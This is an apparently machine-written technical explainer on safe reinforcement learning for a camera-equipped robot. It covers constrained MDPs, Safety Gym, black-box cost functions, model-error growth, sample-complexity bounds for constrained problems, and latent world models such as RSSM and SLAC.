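# Safe policy optimisation with an unknown constraint function, unknown dynamics and image observations

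## What the agent knows and what it must satisfy

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must do its task well while keeping some unwanted event, such as a collision, rare or absent. Much of the work concerns robots, because some actions they try during training may damage them or hurt people nearby.

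The problem is hardest when the agent starts with almost no information. An example is a small wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera that has to drive to one goal after another and should avoid circular hazard areas scattered over the floor. It has no map, no description of how its motors move it, and no rule for telling a hazard from bare floor. An alarm sounds only while the robot is inside a hazard. The robot has to use the camera images, the alarm, the task score and its own motor commands to learn to reach goals without setting off the alarm more often than a fixed limit allows.

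### The constrained decision process

The robot acts in episodes of a fixed number of time steps and starts again after each one. At each step *t*, the world is in a state sₜ, which includes the robot's position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazards. The robot takes an action aₜ, here a command to its wheels. The dynamics are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) writes this rule as a probability distribution, sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ), so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The reward rₜ measures progress on the task. The cost cₜ is the safety signal, which is 1 while the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Learning has to improve the policy π, the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed.

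A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism usually credited to Eitan Altman's work of the 1990s, puts these pieces together as one optimisation problem over policies:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The sums run over one episode, and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The number d is the cost budget, and a person chooses it. With a 0/1 cost the second sum simply counts the steps spent in violation. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever route led there. (Some papers discount later costs, in which case the sum is no longer a plain count.)

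Keeping the cost separate from the reward lets the designer set an acceptable level of safety directly, instead of guessing which penalty would produce it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine beforehand and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the agent exceeds its cost budget and falls while it stays within it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the announcement, that no one can check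 before training which fine corresponds to which level of safety. A fine that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything.

They also consider the objection that someone still has to write the cost function, so a constraint may only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour. Their reply is partly a conjecture: they expect a separate list of prohibitions to be easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, because "do not hit a person" holds whatever the robot is building. That may be right, but a CMDP still protects only against what the cost function marks as unsafe. If a dangerous patch of floor never triggers the alarm, the robot incurs no cost for crossing it.

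### Budgets and limits at every step

A limit on the expected total cost is a weak guarantee, because single episodes can exceed it. Suppose d is 25. A robot that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode meets the budget, and so does one that spends none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the safety requirement. Four of them, simplified here to a 0/1 cost without discounting, show how much the guarantees differ.

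| Requirement | In symbols | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected budget (the CMDP) | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | Episodes far above d, if others fall below it |
| Budget in every episode | P(Σ cₜ ≤ d) = 1 | Up to d violations in each episode |
| Chance constraint | P(no violation in the episode) ≥ 1 − δ | Any number of violations in a share δ of episodes |
| Limit at every step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for all t | No violations |

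Which form of constraint fits depends on the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Energy use adds up, so a limit on the total is the natural form, whereas the harm of driving into a person does not add up in this way.

The expected budget d relates to the chance constraint because the probability that an episode contains any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. This is true because every episode with a violation has at least one violating step. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes have no violations. A budget of 25 gives no useful bound, since a probability is always at most 1. As and colleagues interpret the budget as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. That interpretation works for a step picked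 at random from an episode, but it fails for the episode as a whole unless d is below 1.

Satisfying a chance constraint does not guarantee that the expected number of violations stays within budget. A robot that has no violations in 99% of its episodes and 100 in each of the others satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but its expected count is 1 per episode, a hundred times a budget of 0.01. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that constraining the expected total of a suitable cost can imply the chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. They list the restriction to expected totals as a limitation of their own earlier method, since robotics requirements often concern the probability of a collision during an episode. The two constraints are equivalent when both limits are zero, because costs are never negative and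 an expected total of 0 therefore means that the probability of a violation at any step is zero.

### Safety during training and after it

None of these formulas specifies when the requirement applies. A robot can exceed its budget in thousands of training episodes and still finish with a policy that meets it. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it does on a factory floor. OpenAI gives the example of a robot arm that starts training by flailing at random while people work nearby.

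Researchers have meant at least two things by safety during training. Mestres and colleagues want every intermediate policy to satisfy the constraint, up to some error and with high probability. These policies may still produce occasional violations if the constraint allows them. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is stricter, requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 even while the agent is learning. Wachi and colleagues associate the strict every-step version with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where a single bad action may be unacceptable.

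A robot with no prior information cannot meet the strict version, because until it first receives a violation signal it has no evidence about what triggers one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* that early violations are inevitable in their setting, and they aim to keep them few. They consider violations tolerable when the result is undesirable but not disastrous, as when a fruit-picking robot bruises tomatoes, or when the unsafe experience comes from old records or a simulator.

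Ray and colleagues propose measuring cost during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps taken. If the cost rate times the episode length is at most d, training episodes stayed within the budget on average. They acknowledge that an average has weaknesses, since a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can dilute high costs at the start.

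### What a black-box constraint withholds

The robot knows that a limit exists and what its budget is. It does not know the constraint function, a black box that assigns a cost to each state.

The first is the constraint's formula. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* separates explicit constraints, which have a closed-form expression that a program can check numerically, from implicit ones, which the agent must learn a function to check. "Stay at least half a metre from the point (2, 3)" is explicit if the robot knows its own coordinates. Avoiding the hazards on the robot's floor is an implicit constraint.

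The agent also lacks the constraint's gradient, so it doesn't know which small change would make things safer. *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026), a paper on black-box optimisation, describes constraints that a solver can evaluate but not differentiate. Those constraints are still quantifiable, meaning that each evaluation returns a real number measuring how badly the trial point fails. A 0/1 alarm gives less information, because it returns 1 everywhere inside the hazard and 0 everywhere outside, whether the agent is a centimetre away or across the room.

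Finally, the robot does not have the constraint value at states it has not visited. To learn whether the patch of floor ahead is safe, it must either drive there or predict the answer from places it has already tried. A query in much of black-box optimisation takes only computing time, but here the robot queries a state by visiting it, which may cause an accident if the state is dangerous.

The robot's alarm gives the agent some information about the constraint by signalling each violation as it happens. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015) describes a harsher case, the hidden constraint, which is missing from the problem given to the solver. Its example is minimising a function of log *x* when the problem doesn't state that *x* must be positive, so the restriction appears only when someone tries zero or a negative number. The simulated hazard is also relaxable,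 which in optimisation means that the constraint can be broken and the task still given a meaningful score. A robot can drive through a painted circle and go on collecting reward, whereas driving into a stairwell would end the run.

### States, observations and images

So far the policy has had access to the state, but the robot has only its camera. An observation is the sensor data from one step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) models it as a sample xₜ ~ X(sₜ) that carries partial information about the state. This makes the decision problem partially observable, and adding a cost budget makes it a constrained partially observable Markov decision process.

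In their experiments each observation is a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, but a single image still leaves out information that matters for safety. It does not show how fast the robot is moving. The camera does not cover what lies behind or beside the robot, and may no longer show the circle that the wheels are crossing. Objects also block the view. In one test task the robot pushes a box to a goal, and the box hides the surroundings during the push. Hogewind and colleagues' agent stayed safe on that task but made little progress, as did the earlier image-based agent of As and colleagues. Agents that used other sensors instead of a camera earned much higher rewards, and Hogewind and colleagues attribute the difference to the blocked view.

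The agent needs memory because a hazard that was ahead two seconds ago and has since left the frame is probably now close by. The best policy, π(aₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), depends on the whole history of observations and actions, which grows with every step. Practical systems compress this history into a latent state, a short vector that stands in for the true state.

### Where the combined problem comes from

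Learning methods differ in how they handle the unknown dynamics. A model-free method improves the policy directly from the rewards and costs it has collected, without learning to predict the next state. It estimates how good and how safe a policy is by running that policy and averaging the results.

A model-based method fits a model of the dynamics to recorded transitions, then uses it to predict the results of a course of action. It repeatedly gathers data, fits the model and plans with it, so that some of the trial and error takes place inside the model.

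Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a black-box constraint function and unknown dynamics together make the problem hard to optimise, especially when the observations are high-dimensional. They noted that most earlier model-based work on constraints had assumed either a prior model of the dynamics or a known structure for the constraint, such as a formula or a finite list of unsafe sets. Their motivating case was a vehicle whose only observations are images. Accident records are easy to collect, but no one can write a formula for which images show an unsafe situation, because a car can go wrong in too many ways.

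The 2020 paper poses the problem with images but tests its planner, which uses a learned model and a learned constraint, without them. According to the appendix, the researchers replaced the simulator's standard distance readings with the relative coordinates of the surrounding objects because coordinates made the dynamics easier to learn. In 2022, As and colleagues took up the image version, with the reward and cost functions unknown as well as the dynamics.

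### Safety Gym

All three groups ran their tests in Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. It runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator and offers three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so even driving straight requires coordinating the two driven wheels. Doggo walks on four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee.

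The three tasks are to drive to a goal, press the correct button, and push a box to a goal. A new target appears after each success, and the reward includes a bonus for getting closer to the target. The things to avoid include hazards (non-physical circles on the ground), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 at a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

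Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no constraints, level 1 has some unsafe elements, and level 2 is dense with them. Levels 1 and 2 together give 18 constrained environments. Training on all of them takes a lot of computation, so Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set, SG6, for groups with limited computing power. It consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. The wheeled robot example at the start is close to CarGoal1 with a camera fitted.

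Safety Gym usually replaces vision with a simulated lidar, a ring of distance readings in which each sensor responds to only one kind of object. An agent with these readings doesn't have to learn what a hazard looks like, because the sensors already separate hazards from goals. Hogewind et al. and As et al. replaced the readings with first-person images, so their agents also had to learn to tell hazards from goals.

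Safety Gym does not prescribe a budget. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and set d = 25, which allows violations in 2.5% of steps. Three years later, Hogewind and colleagues called this the standard budget. Even this allowance was demanding. Across the 18 constrained environments, Ray and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation, a common model-free algorithm, with a version that used a Lagrange multiplier. The constrained version reduced the average overshoot of the budget to about 3% of the unconstrained version's, but it earned about a quarter of the reward.

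## Why the unknowns make each other worse

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the wheeled robot has explored half of its floor. A goal worth a reward R lies beyond a strip of blue floor that the robot has never touched and cannot go around. The blue floor is harmless in world A and a hazard in world B. The two worlds are otherwise identical, including every image the camera can take.

Until the robot touches the strip, its observations have the same probabilities in both worlds. Under any learning rule, the robot therefore drives onto the strip with the same probability p in A and in B. It violates the constraint in B with probability p, and it misses the goal in A with probability 1 − p, losing (1 − p)R on average. A rule that keeps the risk in B to 1% loses 99% of the reward in A on average. Collecting more data from the explored half or using a better algorithm doesn't change this.

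Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a harsher version for a learner that, in each of T rounds, either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and gives no information about what the policy would have earned. In a good environment the policy always earns 1. In a bad one it earns 1 − κ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar the situation is and κ how fast rewards can fall with unfamiliarity. Every situation in the proof has ‖x‖ = T. A learner that never tries the policy loses T in the good environment, and one that tries it even once loses at least κT − 1 in the bad one. If the two environments are equally likely, the expected loss is at least half the smaller of these amounts. Both amounts grow linearly with T, so the loss per round never shrinks towards zero.

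That proof only works if harm can grow without limit. When harm is bounded, a learner can try an action to find out whether it is unsafe. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, study repeated choice among slot machines, some of them unsafe. Their rule discards every unsafe machine with probability 1 after a finite expected number of rounds, and the number of unsafe pulls does not grow with the length of the run. However, it also discards some safe machines, and more of them if it has to finish sooner. The two-world argument is therefore most damaging to the requirement of no violation at any step. If 25 violating steps are allowed, the robot can drive onto the blue strip once to find out whether it is safe.

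Access to an expert only partly solves the problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor what to do either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The paper also shows that if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of questions and the gap between agent and mentor fall to zero.

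### Assumptions that break the tie

A guarantee of safety during learning requires either something that distinguishes world A from world B or an acceptable alternative for the robot while it cannot tell them apart.

One such assumption is a known policy that is strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the budget by some margin. Suppose the robot starts with a safe policy that violates the constraint on an average of 5 steps per episode, against a budget of 25. If an episode has 1,000 steps, no policy can have a cost above 1,000. If the robot tries an arbitrary new policy with probability q and otherwise uses the safe one, its expected cost is at most 5(1 − q) + 1,000q. This stays within the budget as long as q is no more than about 2%, so the robot can try any policy, however risky, in about one episode out of fifty.

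For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that knows a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, keep the expected costs of every policy it runs within the limits. If the learner has to discover such a policy, the paper only bounds the total violation by a constant. If no violations at all were allowed, the timid policy would have to incur zero cost, and there would be no room for the 2% of experiments. The robot could stay safe by following the timid policy, but it would learn nothing about the blue strip.

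Another assumption is that safety varies smoothly. Suppose the robot can measure a safety margin that is positive on safe floor and changes by at most κ per metre. If it measures a margin of g, everything within g/κ metres is safe. The robot can drive to the edge of that disc, measure again and extend the safe region step by step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a probabilistic form of this argument. The method needs a set of initially safe states but no backup policy, and it provably explores the whole region that the agent can reach safely. Plaut and colleagues similarly assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses this assumption to let the agent act alone when its state is close to earlier queries and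 have it ask otherwise.

Smoothness is of little use without a graded signal, and the robot's 0/1 alarm gives no margin from which to compute a radius. Suppose the robot drives along a straight line and knows that the margin falls linearly. If it reads a margin of 3 at the start and 2 after one metre, it can calculate that the hazard's edge is three metres from the start without having been there. If it has only the alarm, and the alarm is silent at both points, the edge could be anywhere ahead. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, call the states whose safety remains undecided the region of disagreement, and show that it can be much larger with binary labels than with noisy numerical ones.

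Their algorithm still takes no unsafe action during training. It starts from a known safe policy and a class of candidate safety rules that contains the true one. Between episodes, a labeller judges actions that the agent could have taken in the states it saw. The labeller matters most for the two-world argument, because it lets the agent learn that an action is unsafe without taking it, which the robot cannot learn from the alarm.

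### Model errors grow along a plan

A robot with a learned model can avoid some of these experiments by predicting where its actions lead. The prediction is only useful if it stays accurate for the whole plan.

Let f be the true dynamics, here without randomness, and f̂ the learned model. Starting from the same state, apply the same actions in both. After t steps the true state is sₜ, the predicted state is ŝₜ, and the distance between them is Eₜ. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most e in one step from any state, and that the true dynamics stretch the gap between two states by at most a factor L per step. Then

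Eₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f(ŝₜ, aₜ)‖ + ‖f(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ≤ e + L·Eₜ

The first term is the new error made at this step, and the second is the old error carried forward. Since E₀ = 0, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two, and after H steps

E_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is simply eH. With a one-step error of 2 cm, the bound takes these values:

| Stretch per step, L | After 8 steps | After 15 steps |
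|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 16 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.2 | 33 cm | 1.4 m |

When L is below 1, the dynamics pull nearby states together and the error can never exceed e/(1 − L), which is 10 cm here. When L is above 1, the error can grow exponentially. Some errors cancel in practice, but a safety guarantee has to cover these worst cases.

If two hazards have a gap of 2 m between their edges, a plan must keep the predicted position at step 8 at least 33 cm from each edge to be sure of avoiding both, which leaves a corridor 1.34 m wide. At step 15 the plan needs 1.4 m on each side, and no corridor remains. A planner that respects the error bound then rejects a gap the real robot could easily drive through, while one that ignores it may accept a path that is predicted to pass a metre from a hazard but actually goes through the middle of it. Reward is less sensitive to position errors.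 An error of 33 cm changes a distance-based reward by no more than moving 33 cm would, whereas an error of 1 cm across a hazard's edge changes the cost from 0 to 1.

Liu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the danger with a robot that can take a long route round a fire or a short one past it. The short route gives more reward, and a single inaccurate model may predict that it is safe. Replanning after every step removes the accumulated error because each new plan starts from a fresh observation. But a robot that takes 15 steps to stop still has to foresee a collision at least 15 steps ahead.

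### When the way back is uncertain

Unknown dynamics also leave a robot unsure whether it can undo a move. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return to a home state. The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics. A policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability is an average over both the belief and chance events.

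Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is, in general, NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. When the dynamics are known, linear programming solves both ordinary and constrained decision problems efficiently. The problem becomes hard when the agent has only a belief about the dynamics, because one return policy has to work across all the dynamics that the agent considers possible.

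In a small example from Moldovan and Abbeel, an agent considers two worlds equally likely. The way home from state B leads up in one world and left in the other, so an agent that goes to B has a way back but does not know which direction to take. Averaging the two worlds into one model does not solve this, since Moldovan and Abbeel also construct a case in which a policy is safe under the average model but unsafe under the agent's belief over worlds.

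Their remedy is a stricter condition that an algorithm can check quickly. It uses the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome differs between the possible worlds. If an action always moves the agent up in half of the worlds and always moves it left in the other half, the penalty is 0.5, subtracted from a quantity that can be at most 1. Every policy that meets the condition is δ-safe, but the condition also excludes some δ-safe policies, so the agent may explore less than it could. The method handled grid worlds of up to 50 × 100 cells.

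The theorem concerns the ability to return home, rather than a budget on expected cost. It is a worst-case result, so some CMDPs with unknown dynamics may still be tractable. But unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find the exact set of safe exploration policies under an arbitrary belief.

### The price of allowing no violation

Setting computation aside, a learner's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) bounds this number for a learner with a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) bounds it for a learner that has to act through whole episodes.

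In both cases there are S states and A actions. H is the episode length, and in the simulator version, which discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, 1/(1 − γ) plays a similar role. The Slater constant ζ is the distance between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers are:

| Cost of the returned policy | Queries to a simulator | Episodes of experience |
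|---|---|---|
| At most d + ε | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SAH³ / ε² |
| At most d | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

The top row matches what an unconstrained problem needs, so the constraint adds almost nothing to the data requirement if small violations are acceptable. The bottom row requires H²/ζ² times as many episodes, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the corresponding increase in the simulator setting.

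The factor comes from the safety margin the learner needs. To be sure of staying within d, the learner aims for d − Δ, where Δ covers its estimation error. It can gain that margin by mixing in a share Δ/ζ of the safest policy. Since two policies differ by at most H in total reward, this lowers the reward by up to HΔ/ζ. Keeping the loss below ε requires Δ to be at most εζ/H. The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within εζ/H instead of ε, and the number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

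With 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25 and a safest policy that costs 5, ζ is 20 and the factor is 2,500. A budget of 0.01 would guarantee that at least 99% of episodes have no violation, but ζ would then be at most 0.01 and the factor at least ten billion. With a budget of zero, ζ is also zero and the bound is infinite. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same 1/ζ² in its upper bound for problems that aren't divided into episodes.

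Both analyses treat the cost function as known and state that learning it would hardly change the result. This is plausible in the tabular setting, where the cost of an action in a state is one number while the dynamics are a distribution over next states. The claim also depends on the learner being able to visit every state-action pair any number of times, including the unsafe ones. The strict requirement applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, so the episodes that produced the data may violate it.

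### What images do to these methods

All four entries in the table grow in proportion to S. Each of the 12,288 numbers in a 64 × 64 colour image usually takes one of 256 values, so there are about 10^29,592 possible images. A coarser grid hardly helps, because ten bins per coordinate, which would divide a two-dimensional position into only 100 cells, still divide the image into 10^12,288. Almost all of those images will never occur, but the robot doesn't know in advance which ones will, and it will almost never see the same one twice.

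Methods that extend a safe region by closeness avoid counting cells, but they need a distance that reflects danger, which pixel distance doesn't. A slight turn of the robot changes thousands of pixels without making it any less safe, while rolling 1 cm forward over the edge of a hazard may change almost none. The safety margin can then vary enormously between nearly identical images, so κ becomes very large and the radius g/κ shrinks to almost nothing. Even where closeness is meaningful, high dimension is a problem. Liaw and Plaut's own cautious algorithm has a loss bound that is exponential in the number of input dimensions, and they consider it most useful when there are few.

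Gaussian processes have the same weakness and also scale badly to large datasets. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function at a new point by weighting the values measured at earlier points, usually giving more weight to closer ones. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which is why it is popular in safe exploration. The standard calculation stores a number for every pair of data points and solves a system of equations, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps give a million points and 10¹² pairs, which take up about 8 terabytes at the usual precision. Liu and colleagues add in the 2020 paper that Gaussian processes struggle with complicated and discontinuous dynamics, such as those of a robot that hits a wall. They used an ensemble of neural networks for this reason.

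A model-free method avoids all of this by estimating, from sampled episodes, how to change the policy's parameters to lower cost. For each episode, it computes the parameter change that would make the actions taken more likely and multiplies it by the episode's total cost, then averages the results across episodes. The average is noisy because the same total is applied to a thousand actions, most of which had nothing to do with the violation.

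Rare violations make the cost gradient estimate even noisier. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, a batch of 100 contains none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the estimated gradient is then zero. Even estimating the 1% rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues report that such errors can cause poor constraint satisfaction in Constrained Policy Optimization, a model-free algorithm that tries to keep every update within the budget.

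A graded safety signal again makes the problem easier. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a gradient method with a penalty that rises steeply as the system nears a violation and a step size chosen to keep each update safe. The method scales better with dimension than earlier safe methods, but it needs measurements, possibly noisy, of how close the system is to a violation.

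### Theory for rich observations

Images would be manageable if a few hidden states produced all of them. This is the case in a Block MDP, a decision problem with m latent states and a function ψ that maps each observation to the one latent state that could have produced it. The dynamics and reward depend on the observation only through ψ. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023) calls this property decodability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once the agent has learned a good decoder, the problem reduces to a tabular one with m states, and m replaces S in the bounds. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) proved that the number of samples can be polynomial in m, the episode length and the complexity of the class of possible decoders, with no explicit dependence on the number of possible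 images.

Learning the decoder requires samples and computation of its own. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) gives a lower bound on the samples needed even when the agent knows the latent dynamics and only the link from latent states to observations is uncertain. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that Block MDPs are typically computationally intractable, so researchers in this area measure an algorithm's running time by the number of calls it makes to a supervised learner, which the theory assumes is perfect.

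The 2019 result has no constraints. Two 2026 papers add them for low-rank problems, in which the probability of the next state is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, φ(s, a) and μ(s′), and the learner has to discover φ. Block MDPs are a special case. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total shortfall in reward and the total constraint violation over K episodes. Both bounds grow as √K for the policies the algorithm returns, and as K^(3/4) for the policies it executes, which include random exploratory actions. For the executed policies, the bound on average violation per episode therefore falls as K^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes. In the violation total, an episode below the limit can offset one above it. If only excesses count, the bound for executed policies worsens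 to K^(7/8). Zhou and colleagues state that none of these bounds implies safety in each episode during learning.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also obtains K^(3/4) bounds on reward regret and constraint violation, independent of the size of the state space. However, the bounds leave out the 2H auxiliary samples that the algorithm collects for every trajectory they count, where H is the episode length. Each sample requires following the previous policy to some step and then taking a random action. With 1,000-step episodes, the bounds therefore leave out 2,000 of every 2,001 trajectories, and a physical robot could violate the constraint during any of them. The experiments also replace the proven method of learning φ with a simpler one that the theorem doesn't cover.

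Theory for rich observations therefore now covers constraints, but under assumptions that the camera robot doesn't meet. The results in both papers require a finite list of candidate models or features that contains the true one, and they treat the current observation as the full state. The second assumption fails when a box blocks the camera or a hazard has left its view.

### How the difficulties combine

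The robot with a camera has to run its learned parts one after another. It infers its present state from images, predicts future states with the dynamics model, and passes those predictions to the cost model, which labels them safe or unsafe. An error in the first part enters the second as a starting error E₀, and the bound becomes

E_H ≤ L^H·E₀ + e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If the robot misjudges its position by 5 cm at the start, the 8-step bound for L = 1.2 and e = 2 cm rises from 33 to 54 cm, and the 15-step bound rises from 1.4 to 2.2 m.

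The cost model then receives ŝ_H in place of s_H. Its prediction can be wrong because the model has misplaced the hazard's edge, or because the true and predicted states lie on opposite sides of that edge. Both errors are most likely near hazards. A robot that avoids hazards collects few violation labels and records few movements near them, so the one-step error e is probably larger there than in areas the robot visits often. If e is 5 cm instead of 2 cm, the 8-step bound is 82 cm even if the starting state is known exactly. A margin calculated from average model error is then too small near hazards.

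Optimisation makes this worse, because a planner compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward among those that appear safe. Suppose 500 candidates are unsafe, and the models wrongly classify each as safe with probability 1%, independently. The chance that at least one appears safe is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the unsafe plans are shortcuts through a hazard, they probably also have the highest predicted reward, so the planner can choose an unsafe plan almost every time even though the models correctly reject 99% of them on average.

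More data would reduce all these errors, but the robot has to collect that data in the states it is meant to avoid. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* has its agent look for policies that together reach every latent state with nearly the highest possible probability, so that the decoder is trained on examples of each. Some of the robot's latent states are hazards, so covering every state would mean driving into them.

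## Learning a compact state and its dynamics from images

A latent world model gives the robot a latent state, a short vector that it can update after each image and predict forward without new images. The model learns this state and its dynamics from recorded images, actions, rewards and costs. Nobody specifies which variables the vector should contain, so the designer can't tell by looking at it whether it represents the hazards.

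### From images to a latent state

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which As and colleagues later used in their safe agent. Its latent state has two parts. The memory hₜ is a vector that a recurrent network computes from the previous latent state and action. The random vector zₜ covers what the memory does not determine. At each time step:

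1. The recurrent network updates the memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The transition model predicts a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) without using the new image.
3. The encoder combines the memory with the new image xₜ into a corrected distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), and the model draws zₜ from it.
4. Output networks, or heads, predict the image, the reward and, in safe versions, the cost from hₜ and zₜ.

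To predict the future, the model draws each zₜ from the transition model instead of the encoder. It doesn't need to generate images, because the reward and cost heads work directly on the latent state. A planner can therefore compare thousands of action sequences at every step.

Hafner and colleagues found both the deterministic and random parts of the model crucial. A purely deterministic model predicts a single future, even when a moving obstacle might turn left or right, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. A purely random model has trouble carrying information over many steps. It could learn to preserve that information by setting the noise to zero for some of the numbers in the state, but training may not find that solution.

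*Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (SLAC; Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019) dropped the deterministic memory. Its latent state consists of two random vectors, the second depending on the first. In the safe version by Hogewind and colleagues, the vectors have 32 and 200 entries, and together they hold about a fiftieth as many numbers as the image. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this fully random latent state did slightly better than a version with deterministic paths, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. They attribute the result to SLAC never predicting several steps ahead. Its policy learns from latent states that the encoder has just corrected with an image, so information does not have to survive a long chain of random draws. An agent that predicts 15 steps ahead without images needs the memory more.

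### What each part of the loss keeps

Hogewind and colleagues train their model by minimising one sum over recorded sequences:

loss = Σₜ [ −log p(xₜ | zₜ) − log p(rₜ | zₜ) − log p(cₜ | zₜ) + KL( q(zₜ | xₜ, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ]

Each −log term is small when the model assigns a high probability to what the robot recorded. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Minimising the sum raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data.

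For a Gaussian image head with variance σ², the image term is the squared pixel error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. It makes the latent state keep whatever changes many pixels, such as the walls and the direction the camera faces. It also lets the model learn before the robot has received any reward. Lee and colleagues found that an agent learned faster if its model had first trained on data from random actions. A larger σ² weakens the image term relative to the others, and Hogewind and colleagues got better results with a fairly large value of 0.4.

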